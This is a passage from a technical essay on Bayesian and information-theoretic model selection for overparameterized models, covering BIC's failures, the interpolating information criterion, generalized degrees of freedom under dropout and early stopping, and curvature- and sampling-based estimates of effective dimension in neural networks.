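Berger and Pericchi give an example in which the number of parameters grows with the data, although only one parameter is of interest. Each pair of observations has its own mean, all pairs share one variance, and the aim is to test a value of that variance. More pairs give more information about the variance, but only two observations ever give information about each mean. Berger and Pericchi conclude that methods like BIC, which assume a fixed number of parameters, do not apply.

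In *Consistency of Objective Bayes Factors as the Model Dimension Grows*, Moreno, Girón and Casella (2010) studied the choice between two normal linear regressions, one nested in the other. They proved that BIC is consistent if the dimension of the larger model grows like n^b with b below 1. If the dimension grows in proportion to n, BIC selects the smaller model even when the larger one is true and clearly different, because the larger model improves the log-likelihood in proportion to n while its penalty grows in proportion to n log n. Clustering, spline regression and the detection of many change points belong to this second case.

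Maruyama found that BIC can be inconsistent even when d/n tends to zero. Let p be the number of groups, r the number of observations per group and c the variance of the true means divided by the noise variance. When both p and r grow, BIC is consistent only if p grows more slowly than e(1 + c)^r / r, so r must grow at least as fast as log p. In simulations with r = 5, c = 1 and unknown noise variance, BIC chose the true model in 95 percent of runs with two groups but 3 percent with 50 groups, although the larger data set had 25 times as many observations. The exact Bayes factor (the ratio of the two models' evidences) under Maruyama's prior chose the true model in 88 percent of runs with two groups and 100 percent with 50.

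Exact Bayesian selection can also choose the wrong model in this regime. In the example with five observations per group, it selects the model with all means zero if the average squared mean is below 0.23, even when some means are nonzero. But when that average is below 0.2, predicting zero for every group gives a smaller error than using the observed group means, so the simpler model nearly always predicts better when it is selected. Maruyama defends this kind of inconsistency on the same grounds.

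The size of the blind spot depends on the prior. Moreno and colleagues discuss a theorem of Berger, Ghosh and Mukhopadhyay that a prior mixing over all possible variances for the means, including arbitrarily small ones, eliminates the blind spot. With d fixed, such a change to the prior would affect only the bounded terms. When d grows with n, the same change can determine which model is selected, however many observations there are.

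### Neal's infinitely wide networks

Radford Neal argued in the 1990s that Bayesians don't need to match the size of a network to the size of the data set. His argument starts from the fact that a prior over weights implies a prior over functions. In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a sum of contributions from M hidden units. If the prior variance of each outgoing weight is proportional to 1/M, the variance of the sum stays the same as M grows. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs then approach a joint normal distribution, so the prior over functions converges to a Gaussian process.

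Two very wide networks therefore have almost the same prior over functions, and so almost the same evidence for a data set, even if one has ten times as many weights. Neal (1994) concludes that with such priors there is no need to limit the number of units to avoid overfitting. By contrast, the BIC penalty for the digit network rises by thousands of nats with each additional hidden unit.

The regression formula gives the same answer for a network of M tanh units whose incoming weights are fixed and whose outgoing weights are free. This network is a linear regression on M covariates, each between −1 and 1. With one output, noise variance 1 and a prior variance of 1/M for each outgoing weight, the bound above applies with B = 1. The penalty is then at most 0.35 nats per observation, however many units the network has.

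In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal tested the idea by sampling from the posterior, and large networks with priors of this kind gave good results on small data sets. Williams notes in *Computing with infinite networks* that Neal's result proves the limiting Gaussian process exists but does not give its covariance function, which is needed for predictions. He derives that function for some priors and activation functions.

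The argument requires scaling the prior. If every outgoing weight keeps a prior variance of 1, the output variance grows with M and the prior over functions does not converge. Neal's conclusion applies to predictions averaged over the posterior, not to those of a single trained weight setting.

### Comparing models that fit the data exactly

A network with more parameters than observations can often fit every training label exactly, which is called interpolation. Every interpolating network has the same training loss, so the loss doesn't help choose between them. Hodgkinson and colleagues derived the Interpolating Information Criterion (IIC) for this case, starting from the marginal likelihood, as BIC does.

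Suppose a model has d parameters and N training labels, with d larger than N. The weight settings that fit all the labels typically form a surface of dimension d − N, along which the likelihood is constant, so BIC's Gaussian approximation fails. Hodgkinson and colleagues instead integrate over the model's N predictions. They group the weight settings that give the same predictions and add up the prior probability in each group, which gives a prior over prediction vectors. A new model with this prior, whose N parameters are the predictions themselves, has exactly the same evidence as the original model, and its likelihood has an ordinary peak. They call this correspondence Bayesian duality. As the assumed noise shrinks to zero, the evidence approaches the density of the prior over predictions at the observed labels.

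In linear regression with one output, N = n and this density is explicit. If the prior gives each weight variance τ, the predictions are normal with covariance τXXᵀ, and

−log p(data) = (n/2) log(2πτ) + ½ log det(XXᵀ) + ‖θ*‖² / (2τ)

where θ* is the shortest weight vector that fits every label. The IIC uses the τ that makes this quantity smallest, which is ‖θ*‖²/n. Multiplying by 2/n and dropping constants gives

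IIC = 2 log ‖θ*‖ + (1/n) log det(XXᵀ) − log n

BIC in the same units, with the noise variance estimated from the data, is 2 log ‖residuals‖ + (d/n − 1) log n. An interpolating model has zero residuals, so its BIC is minus infinity however many parameters it has. The IIC uses the length of θ* in place of the residuals and does not contain d. Copying every covariate ten times divides the squared length of θ* by ten and raises the determinant term by log 10, so the IIC does not change.

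For nonlinear models, the criterion has three main terms and a correction for the number of labels:

- a measure of how far the best interpolating weights are from the peak of the prior;
- the sharpness, which is (1/N) times the log determinant of the neural tangent kernel matrix, and is larger when small changes of the weights change the predictions more;
- a curvature term that compares the shape of the prior along the interpolating surface with its shape at the peak.

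Hodgkinson and colleagues tested the linear version on random subsamples of 1,000 MNIST images. The test error rose near d = n and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Outside a critical region around d = n, BIC for smaller d and the IIC for larger d together followed the shape of the test error.

The derivation requires smooth predictions, a unique best interpolator and weights that can fit each training label independently. It does not cover classifiers trained with cross-entropy, because fitting a class label means satisfying an inequality, not an equation. Hodgkinson and colleagues suggest using a squared-error score for classifiers. The criterion also needs a prior, which for a trained network is often implicit in the choice of optimizer. A poor guess at the prior directly affects the criterion's first term.

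*A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion* (2023) relates the criterion to test error, using the same derivation to bound the expected error on new data for a wide class of models and priors. Hu and Hodgkinson (2026) state a simple bound of this type in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*. Its main term is the negative log evidence divided by √n. The negative log evidence usually grows in proportion to n, so this bound is better suited to ranking models than to guaranteeing a small error.

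Hu and Hodgkinson also extended the IIC for linear models to interpolators that minimize the sum of |θⱼ|^p, where p = 2 is the squared length used above. In every case the criterion splits into a term for the size of the weights and a term for sharpness. For p = 2 and p = 3, adding parameters generally lowers the size term and raises the sharpness term. For p = 1, which favors solutions with many zero weights, both terms fall as d grows. When p is greater than 2, the criterion stops working if d is too large. With p = 3 and d above 3n, for example, no prior scale minimizes the expression, and Hu and Hodgkinson regard this as a failure of the evidence-based approach.

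They compared the IIC with test error on eight data sets, using random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of random combinations of the inputs. The rank correlations were between 0.79 and 0.85 on a set of facial temperature measurements and between 0.94 and 1.00 on seven image data sets. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the comparison within each data set varied d, and the weight-size term fell almost without exception as d grew. If the test error also falls steadily, any quantity that decreases with d will rank the models just as well.

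Their experiment with polynomial features is more informative, because larger polynomial models do not necessarily predict better. On the temperature data, the IIC did not keep falling as d grew, as it would have if it merely rewarded size. Instead, it roughly followed the test error.

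## How dropout and early stopping change what is being counted

The (d/2) log n penalty also assumes that training has found the weights that fit the data best, which rarely happens with networks. Engineers often use early stopping, which halts training when the loss on held-out examples stops improving. Many networks also train with dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at every step. Both methods change how closely the network fits its training data without changing d.

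### Why training does not end at the maximum

Some classifiers have no finite weights that maximize the likelihood. Suppose 1,000 examples have inputs of 1 or −1, and the label always matches the sign of the input. A logistic model with one weight θ gives each correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so the log-likelihood is −1,000 log(1 + e^(−θ)). This rises towards zero as θ grows but never reaches it. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, notes that some maximum-likelihood coefficients in logistic regression are infinite whenever the classes are separable, meaning that a linear rule can label every example correctly.

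Networks that label every training example correctly have the same problem, because doubling all the weights and biases of the output layer makes every correct label more probable. The digit network that gave probability 1 to every correct label is therefore a limiting case that no finite weights reach.

BIC's quadratic approximation requires the log-likelihood to have a peak, but in the one-weight model the curvature of the log-likelihood vanishes as θ grows. Using the limiting log-likelihood of zero, BIC gives a log evidence of −3.5 nats. The true value is about −20 nats under a standard normal prior on θ and about −1.5 nats under a prior with a standard deviation of 10. The difference between these two values keeps growing with n, whereas in a regular model it would approach a constant.

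The final weight depends on how long training runs. Under gradient descent with small steps, θ is about log t, where t is the learning rate times the number of steps, so θ is about 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. Hastie points out that a small penalty on the squared weights, called ridge regression in linear models and weight decay in networks, restores a finite optimum. This optimum is the peak of the likelihood times a normal prior, not of the likelihood alone.

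### Counting sensitivity instead of parameters

In 1998 the statistician Jianming Ye proposed a measure of complexity that depends on the whole fitting procedure. Change one observed response yᵢ slightly, run the procedure again, and see how far the fitted value ŷᵢ moves. The average rate of movement, added up over all n observations, is the generalized degrees of freedom (GDF). If the responses have independent normal noise of variance σ², this equals

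GDF = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

which is the definition in Carnegie Mellon University's *Degrees of Freedom* (2014), a set of lecture notes.

For ordinary least squares, the generalized degrees of freedom (GDF) equal the number of parameters, d. The fitted values are ŷ = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, so the sensitivity of ŷᵢ to yᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of H. The GDF is the sum of these entries, the trace of H. Cyclically reordering the matrices in a product doesn't change its trace, so tr H = tr((XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX), which is the trace of the d × d identity matrix, or d.

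Generalized degrees of freedom (GDF) also apply to procedures without parameters. Predicting the average response for every observation has a GDF of 1. Predicting the average of the k nearest observations, including the point itself, has a GDF of n/k. Any procedure that reproduces every training response has a GDF of n, so GDF cannot distinguish between two interpolating networks of different sizes.

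GDF measures how much a model's training error understates its error on new responses at the same inputs. The expected squared error on the new responses exceeds the expected training error by exactly 2σ²/n times the GDF. With σ² = 1, this gap is GDF/n nats per observation, so GDF replaces d in AIC, but not in BIC. For ridge regression with a fixed penalty, GDF equals MacKay's γ, which also did not give the right penalty in BIC.

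Rahmouni (2026), in *Information criteria as statistical complexity measures for AI models*, similarly distinguishes architectural complexity, which is visible before training, from statistical complexity, the flexibility the fitted model uses. Rahmouni lists weight decay, dropout and early stopping among the things that can limit statistical complexity.

### Early stopping

Linear regression shows how the count grows during training. Let the loss be ‖y − Xθ‖²/(2n), and let gradient descent start from zero with learning rate η. Along the i-th eigenvector of XᵀX/n, with eigenvalue sᵢ, the gradient is sᵢ(θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ), where θ̂ᵢ is the least-squares value. Each step therefore multiplies the remaining distance θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ by 1 − ηsᵢ. After k steps,

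θᵢ = [1 − (1 − ηsᵢ)^k] θ̂ᵢ

Early stopping scales the fitted values in each direction i by the fraction 1 − (1 − ηsᵢ)^k. If the number of steps k is fixed in advance, the fitted values are still linear in the responses, and the GDF is the sum of these fractions.

In the earlier example, 10 directions have an eigenvalue of 1 and 990 have an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁶. With η = 0.5, gradient descent fits the first 10 almost completely within ten steps but takes millions of steps to fit the other 990.

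| Steps | GDF with early stopping | GDF of matched ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 20,000 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| 1 million | 400 | 340 |
| 10 million | 993 | 835 |
| No limit | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last column uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty of α‖θ‖² to the mean squared error and fits a fraction sᵢ/(sᵢ + α) of each direction. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) matches ridge regression to early stopping by setting α = 1/t, where t = ηk as before. At 20,000 steps this gives α = 1/10,000, which corresponds to the standard normal prior in the earlier example with n = 10,000, and the GDF is 19.8, the same as γ in that example.

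Early stopping always fits at least as large a fraction of each direction as the matched ridge regression, and the two fractions differ by at most about 0.2. Ali and colleagues proved that, for gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, the expected squared error of the estimated weights is at most 1.69 times that of the matched ridge regression, at every stopping time and for any inputs. If one tunes both methods optimally and averages the error over true weights that are equally likely to point in any direction, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22.

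BIC penalizes the weak directions twice if it is evaluated at the early-stopped weights. After 100 steps, training has barely fitted these directions, so for data drawn from the model the log-likelihood is about 500 nats below its maximum. BIC then subtracts another 4,559 nats for the same directions.

Early stopping shrinks the weights as a prior would, but treating the stopped weights as a Bayesian estimate does not repair this, because the corresponding prior does not give a sensible evidence. Ali and colleagues show that every iterate of gradient descent exactly solves a least-squares problem with a quadratic penalty, so it maximizes the likelihood times some normal prior. This prior depends on the inputs and on k, and it becomes extremely wide in the strong directions. Putting it into the exact evidence formula gives a penalty of −(k/2) Σ log(1 − ηsᵢ). That is 347 nats after 100 steps,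 compared with 51 nats for the standard normal prior, and each further step adds 3.5 nats although the predictions hardly change.

In a nonlinear network, the eigenvalues in these formulas change during training, so no single spectrum determines the count. Also, if the training responses influence the stopping time, the fitted values are no longer linear in those responses, and the GDF includes the effect of choosing the stopping time this way.

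### Dropout in linear regression

*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) derives the effect of dropout on linear regression. At each training step, dropout keeps each input xᵢⱼ with probability p and sets it to zero otherwise. Dividing the surviving inputs by p keeps each input's average unchanged. Together, these steps multiply each input by a random factor with mean 1 and variance (1 − p)/p.

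The squared error for observation i, averaged over these factors, is the squared error without dropout plus the variance of the prediction. The factors are independent, so the variances of the inputs' contributions add up to (1 − p)/p × Σⱼ xᵢⱼ²θⱼ². Summing over observations gives

‖y − Xθ‖² + (1 − p)/p × Σⱼ ‖xⱼ‖² θⱼ²

where xⱼ is the column of values of input j. This is a ridge penalty that weights each parameter by the size of its input. If the inputs are standardized, ‖xⱼ‖² = n for every j, and dropout is ordinary ridge regression with α = (1 − p)/p.

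If the standardized inputs are also orthogonal, every eigenvalue is 1. The fitted fraction is then 1/(1 + (1 − p)/p) = p, so the GDF is p·d, which is 500 for 1,000 inputs and p = ½. Srivastava and colleagues recommend p between 0.5 and 0.8 for hidden units, so in this setting dropout at those rates removes at most half of the count.

The GDF can be very different when the inputs are correlated. If the total variance in the 1,000-direction example is spread evenly over 1,000 inputs, each input has a variance of about 0.01. With p = ½, the fit then keeps 99 percent of each strong direction and 0.01 percent of each weak one, so the GDF is 10. Whether dropout makes a model simple therefore depends mostly on the inputs.

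The effect of a fixed prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of dropout does not, because the dropout penalty is a sum over observations and grows in proportion to n. With orthogonal inputs, the estimate converges to p times the true weights. A normal prior with the same effect would have to contain (1 − p)/p times as much information as the data, or an equal amount at p = ½. The likelihood and the penalized likelihood still peak at different weights as n grows, so the usual argument for using either peak in BIC fails.

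### What changes in deep networks

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) showed that even in logistic regression, the dropout penalty depends on the inputs of each example. A weight gets no penalty from examples in which its input is zero, so dropout penalizes rare but informative features only lightly. Examples whose label the model already predicts confidently also add little to the penalty.

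As a result, dropout does not always restore a finite optimum. In the one-weight classifier above, dropping the input makes the prediction ½ for any θ, while a larger θ still improves the fit on examples that keep their input. The best weight therefore remains infinite, though weight decay would make it finite.

Srivastava and colleagues could not derive a simple averaged loss for deep networks, because the available approximations get worse with each layer. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) defines the dropout penalty as the average loss under dropout minus the loss of the same weights without dropout. It shows that in deep ReLU networks this penalty can be negative, can depend on the labels, and need not rise with the dropout rate.

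In deep networks, dropout is not equivalent to adding a prior on the weights, because the penalty it adds can depend on the labels, whereas a prior is fixed without reference to them. In a small example, two hidden units both output 1, and a ReLU unit in the next layer computes the first minus the second, so the network predicts 0. Dropout with p = ½ on the two hidden units, with surviving outputs doubled, changes the prediction to 2 when only the first unit survives, which happens a quarter of the time, and leaves it at 0 otherwise. If the correct answer is 2, dropout lowers the average squared error from 4 to 3, a penalty of −1. If the correct answer is 0, dropout raises the error from 0 to 1, a penalty of +1.

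Dropout also leaves some redundancy in the weights. In the two-weight network f(x) = v ReLU(wx), dropout on the hidden unit adds a penalty proportional to v²w². This penalty depends only on the product vw, so it is the same everywhere on the curve vw = 1. The flat direction therefore remains, and the Fisher matrix is still singular.

In networks with one hidden layer, dropout affects the number of units in use. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) cites several analyses in which averaging over the dropout noise produces a nuclear-norm penalty. The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, and penalizing it favors low-rank matrices. These results describe the averaged loss. Much less theory exists for the weights produced by training with new random masks at every step.

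### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani offered another interpretation, in which dropout training approximates the posterior distribution of a Bayesian network. Each random pattern of dropped units counts as one draw of the weights. Training brings the distribution of these draws as close as possible to the posterior, a method called variational inference. The network makes a prediction by averaging its outputs over several runs with dropout left on.

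This interpretation would matter for model selection because variational inference also yields a lower bound on the log evidence. It is also compatible with negative penalties, since it averages the loss over many weight settings without comparing that average with the loss at a single setting.

Critics object that the spread of the draws reflects the dropout rate more than the data. In a regression with one weight, dropout that keeps the weight with probability p switches it between 0 and θ/p, so its standard deviation is |θ|√((1 − p)/p). At p = ½ this equals |θ| regardless of the number of observations n, while a regular posterior narrows in proportion to 1/√n. Defenders reply that one can also fit p to the data, so that it moves towards 1 as observations accumulate.

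The bound on the evidence has a separate problem. Dropout gives positive probability to weights being exactly zero, which has probability zero under any continuous prior, so the bound is minus infinity. Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by replacing the exact values with very narrow normal distributions. The bound then contains a term that depends on the width of these distributions and the number of weights. This term can be left out during training because it does not affect which weights are best, but it matters when comparing networks of different sizes. The averaged predictions may still be useful, but standard dropout does not provide a replacement for BIC's penalty.

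### Measuring the count in networks

Since GDF is defined by sensitivity to the labels, one can estimate it by changing the labels slightly and retraining. Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for sigmoid classifiers. They added random numbers of order 10⁻⁵ to labels written as vectors of zeros and ones, then retrained with the same starting weights and order of examples. The change in the predicted probabilities gave an estimate from one extra training run. On logistic regressions, where the GDF is known, the estimates were very close to the number of parameters.

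Gao and Jojic then trained a network with two hidden units and nine parameters to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Its GDF was 4. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, and any model that reproduces the label of each combination has a GDF of 4, however many parameters it has. This explanation is simpler than Gao and Jojic's, which relies on symmetries and implicit ties among the weights.

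Their larger networks had one to four hidden layers. On synthetic data with 30 inputs and 5,000 examples, they found roughly one degree of freedom per 100 parameters. Among networks with equal numbers of parameters, the deeper ones had fewer degrees of freedom. On the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 50,000 training images each, networks with up to a few million weights had degrees of freedom in the hundreds and low thousands.

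Weight decay strongly reduced the GDF on all three data sets. Dropout made little difference on the synthetic data and more on the image data, especially CIFAR-10. But Gao and Jojic describe using dropout while pretraining the layers without labels, so these results do not test the penalty that dropout adds to a supervised loss.

They also used the GDF for model selection, by adding twice its value to −2 times the log-likelihood. Across network shapes, this score had rank correlations of 0.985 to 0.994 with the five-fold cross-validation error. The same formula with the parameter count had correlations of −0.67 to −0.95, because it gave poor scores to the large networks that predicted best. On MNIST the GDF correction was at most about 1,600, while the scores ranged from roughly 20,000 to 40,000, so the training loss determined most of the ranking. The experiment therefore shows that penalizing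 every parameter is harmful here, but it hardly tests whether the GDF is the right penalty.

Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, studied much smaller networks, with one hidden layer and a binary outcome. They flipped the labels of 20 out of 200 observations, retrained, and repeated this until they had flipped every label once. After 100 rounds, they regressed each fitted probability on its label and added up the slopes. In one set of simulations the labels were pure noise, with a 30 percent chance of being 1. With ten hidden units, the GDF was:

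| Inputs | Parameters | Weight decay 0.01 | Weight decay 0.05 | Weight decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 binary | 41 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 4 binary | 61 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 8 binary | 101 | 124 | 94 | 59 |
| 8 continuous | 101 | 178 | 143 | 116 |

In the top two rows, the number of input combinations limits the GDF to 4 for two binary inputs and 16 for four, and the GDF comes close to these limits when weight decay is weak. In the bottom row, the GDF exceeds the number of parameters at every level of weight decay. With the weakest decay, the network with 101 parameters fitted the noise well enough to remove about 90 percent of the loss that a constant prediction leaves.

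The GDF also depends on how the labels relate to the inputs. With ten inputs, 1,000 observations and the weakest decay, it was about 102 higher when a network of the same shape had generated the labels than when the labels were random.

Zhou and Landsittel compared the GDF with a cross-validation measure, the training log-likelihood minus the cross-validated log-likelihood. Their data covered 189 births, with low birth weight as the outcome. With ten hidden units and the weakest decay, the best predictors were the mother's weight and her history of premature labor. The two measures agreed for that model, at 9.3 for the GDF and 8.8 for cross-validation, but with all eight predictors the GDF was 125 and the cross-validation measure was 270.

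Zhou and Landsittel prefer the GDF because it varies less and does not assume a correct likelihood, but a stable estimate can still be a poor correction. The network with all eight predictors had a training loss of about 23 nats. Adding the GDF to this gives a predicted loss of 148 on new data, but the cross-validated loss was 293, and a model with no predictors scored 117. The predicted and cross-validated losses differ partly because the GDF concerns new labels at the old inputs, whereas cross-validation also tests the network on new inputs.

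### Degrees of freedom above the number of parameters

Lucas Janson, William Fithian and Trevor Hastie argue that degrees of freedom and model complexity are different things. They show that the degrees of freedom can exceed d and even n, and can fall as a model becomes more flexible.

Choosing among options can raise a model's GDF above its number of parameters. Suppose a regression keeps only the best-fitting of ten orthogonal covariates, and the response is pure noise. The final model has one coefficient, but its GDF is about 3.8, the average of the largest of ten squared standard normal variables. Rahmouni gives stepwise regression, which adds or removes predictors one at a time, as another example. Training also chooses where each hidden unit bends, which is a plausible reason for the 178 degrees of freedom in a network with 101 parameters.

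The GDF can be large even when a model has no continuous parameters. For example, a model might contain only two predictions, −a and a, for a single observation y drawn from a standard normal distribution. Fitting picks the closer one, which is a when y is positive and −a when y is negative. The covariance between y and this prediction is a times the average of |y|, so the GDF is about 0.8a. It is about 8 when a = 10, and it grows without limit as a increases.

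This model is very simple under MDL, because naming one of two predictions takes log 2, or 0.69 nats. The GDF of 8 still correctly measures the gap between training error and error on new data, because the model follows the sign of the noise and a new observation has the opposite sign half the time. The objection therefore applies to using the GDF as a measure of complexity. The GDF remains an exact correction to the training error for squared error at fixed inputs.

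### How large language models are trained now

Dropout has mostly disappeared from the pretraining of large language models, because these models are typically trained on each text only once, which leaves little room for overfitting. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the decline. The original method dropped half the units, language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5 dropped 10 percent, and no dropout is reported for recent open models such as Meta's LLaMA.

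Liu and colleagues tested dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on BERT-base and on two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They also tried dropout during only the first 35 percent of training. The models without dropout had the lowest loss on held-out text. They also did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and marginally better on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The largest model was small by current standards, but the result agrees with the existing practice of training much larger models without dropout.

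Classical early stopping is also of little use when every batch of text is new, because the loss on a batch before the model trains on it is already a loss on unseen data, and memorization does not make it rise. Pretraining therefore usually ends when the planned number of tokens or the computing budget runs out. But a single pass through the data limits the count in the same way as early stopping.

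Linear regression shows this exactly. Suppose stochastic gradient descent makes one pass through n independent observations, using one per step. Each response enters a single update, and every later update multiplies its influence in direction i by 1 − ηsᵢ on average. Summing the influence that remains at the end over all responses gives an expected GDF of Σ [1 − (1 − ηsᵢ)ⁿ], which is the early-stopping formula with k = n. For the 1,000-direction example with n = 10,000 and η = 0.05, the expected GDF is 10.5.

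The final weights of a language model are not the maximum-likelihood estimate for its training text, because more passes would fit that text better. The main regularizer is the amount of fresh text relative to the size of the model. Developers commonly add weight decay, which had the strongest influence on the GDF in Gao and Jojic's networks. The argument fails for text that appears many times in the training data, because the model makes many passes over it, and for fine-tuning on small data sets, where several passes are normal. Liu and colleagues turned dropout back on when they fine-tuned their BERT models, using a rate of 0.15 for the sentence test.

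## Estimating the effective dimension of trained networks

Exact values of λ are known for only a few simple architectures, and measuring the generalized degrees of freedom requires retraining the network. For a large trained network, it is more direct to check how the loss changes as the weights move away from their trained values. Directions in which the loss hardly changes should add little to the effective dimension. Researchers measure the change either by computing the curvature of the loss at the trained weights or by sampling nearby weights.

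### Counting curved directions

The curvature method uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Each eigenvalue sᵢ measures how sharply the loss bends along one direction in weight space. For a chosen scale α, the effective dimensionality is

Σ sᵢ / (sᵢ + α)

In linear regression with a standard normal prior, setting α = 1/n gives MacKay's γ. Directions with curvature well below α add almost nothing.

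Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, applied this formula to deep networks. The Hessian of a network with ten million weights has 10¹⁴ entries, so they computed only its 100 largest eigenvalues. They used the Lanczos method, which needs the Hessian's products with vectors but not the full matrix.

In their main experiment, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) trained ResNet18 image classifiers of many widths on CIFAR-100. Test loss showed double descent as width grew. Among the networks wide enough to reach almost zero training loss, effective dimensionality tracked test loss, so the widest networks had the most parameters but a low effective dimensionality. They also trained convolutional networks of different widths and depths, and found that networks with the same number of parameters could have very different test losses. Among those with low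 training loss, the wide, shallow networks had high effective dimensionality and high test loss, while the deeper ones had lower values of both.

A smaller experiment tested whether moving the weights in flat directions changes what the network computes. The classifier had 2,181 weights and learned to separate 1,000 points arranged in a spiral. Moving the weights within the 500 flattest directions by about 10 units, half the length of the weight vector, left the predicted label of every point unchanged. Moving them by 0.1 in the three most curved directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

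These results support using the count to rank networks that fit their training data about equally well. The count's absolute value is less informative, because a sum over 100 eigenvalues cannot exceed 100 for any network, and the omitted eigenvalues can matter if there are millions of them. In the linear example with 1,000 directions, the 990 weak directions together added almost as much to the count as the 10 strong ones at n = 10,000.

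### Where curvature misleads

The count depends heavily on α, just as γ depends on n in the linear example. The prior and the sample size determine α in a Bayesian linear model, but there is no comparable basis for choosing it when a network is trained without an explicit prior.

The effective dimension also depends on how the network's weights are scaled. In the two-weight network f(x) = v ReLU(wx), the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) for (w, v) compute the same function. The one nonzero eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix is ½(v² + w²), which is 1 at the first setting and about 50 at the second. With α = 1, the effective dimension is therefore 0.50 at the first setting and 0.98 at the second. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compare only networks with the same parameterization.

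Classifiers pose a further difficulty because the curvature of their loss shrinks as they become more confident. The one-weight classifier with perfectly separable data has a curvature of about 0.001 at training time t = 1,000 and about 10⁻⁶ at t = 1,000,000. With α = 10⁻⁴, its count falls from 0.91 to 0.01, although its predicted labels do not change. Wider networks usually fit their training labels more easily, so greater confidence might explain part of the fall in the ResNet18 counts. The experiment does not isolate this effect.

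Murfet and colleagues have a more basic objection and direct it at Maddox and colleagues by name. They argue that measures based on the Hessian's eigenvalues are inappropriate for singular models. Their argument compares the volume of nearly optimal weights at a tolerance t with t^(d/2), the rate at which that volume shrinks in a regular model. If only d′ of the d directions are curved, with curvatures c₁, c₂ and so on, then up to a constant

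−log [V(t) / t^(d/2)] = ½(d − d′) log t + ½ Σ log cᵢ

In a regular model d′ = d, so the first term vanishes and the curvatures determine which minimum has more volume around it. In a singular model the first term grows without limit as t shrinks, while the second stays fixed. So for small t, the number of flat directions matters more than the curvature in the others.

This argument alone would still allow one to count the nonzero eigenvalues. But the Hessian does not distinguish a completely flat direction from one in which the loss rises as u⁴, because the second derivative at u = 0 is zero in both cases. For the tanh unit fitted to pure noise, the count at the origin is therefore 0, although λ = ½. Slightly away from the origin, at v = w = 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.03 and −0.01, so the formula divides by zero when α = 0.01. Using the Fisher matrix avoids the division by zero, because its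 eigenvalues are never negative, but it still does not distinguish a flat direction from the u⁴ case.

Urdshals and colleagues also think the theoretical basis for estimating effective dimension from the Hessian is weak. This objection concerns the limit of large n, but for a finite data set, a direction with tiny curvature adds almost nothing to the complexity penalty, as the exact evidence in linear regression showed. A useful estimate has to account for both finite data and higher-order flatness.

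### Sampling weights near the trained ones

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the volume law behind λ to the region around a single trained setting w* of the weights. The exponent there is the local learning coefficient (LLC), also written λ. For example, the LLC is ¼ for a loss of w₁²w₂⁴. When the loss tolerance is small, halving it requires about λ more bits to specify the weights.

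One cannot measure the volume directly in millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues adapted WBIC, which infers λ from the average loss under a tempered posterior. The change is to keep the samples close to w*. Their estimator works as follows:

1. Take the trained weights w* and record their average training loss L(w*).
2. Define a distribution over weights whose density is proportional to exp(−nβ L(w) − ½κ‖w − w*‖²), with β = 1/log n. The first term favors weights with low loss. The second pulls the samples back towards w*, with a strength κ that the user chooses.
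3. Draw samples by stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. If L_B is the average loss on a small random batch, η the step size and ξ a vector of independent standard normal numbers, each update is

   w ← w − ½η [nβ ∇L_B(w) + κ(w − w*)] + √η ξ

4. Discard the early samples, average the loss over the rest, and multiply the rise in loss by nβ:

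   λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − L(w*))

Each sample takes about as much compute as one training step. For n = 60,000, nβ is about 5,450, so an estimate of 500 means that the sampled weights have an average loss 0.09 nats per example higher than the trained weights.

The estimate assumes that w* is a local minimum, but training usually ends before the loss reaches one. If nearby weights fit better by Δ nats per example, the formula subtracts too high a baseline loss and gives roughly λ − nβΔ. With λ = 500 and n = 60,000, a Δ of 0.09 reduces the estimate to about zero, and a larger Δ makes it negative.

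*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also criticizes the localizing term that pulls samples towards w*, calling it ad hoc, and notes that SGLD needs many passes through the data to converge. It proposes estimating the local volume directly from a small number of samples. It measures the change in the network's predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is at a minimum at the trained weights by construction, even if the training loss is not.

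### When the two methods agree

Suppose the loss rises by ½su² along a direction u. The samples of u are then normal with mean zero and variance 1/(nβs + κ), so the average rise is ½s/(nβs + κ). Multiplying by nβ gives

½ s / (s + α), with α = κ/(nβ)

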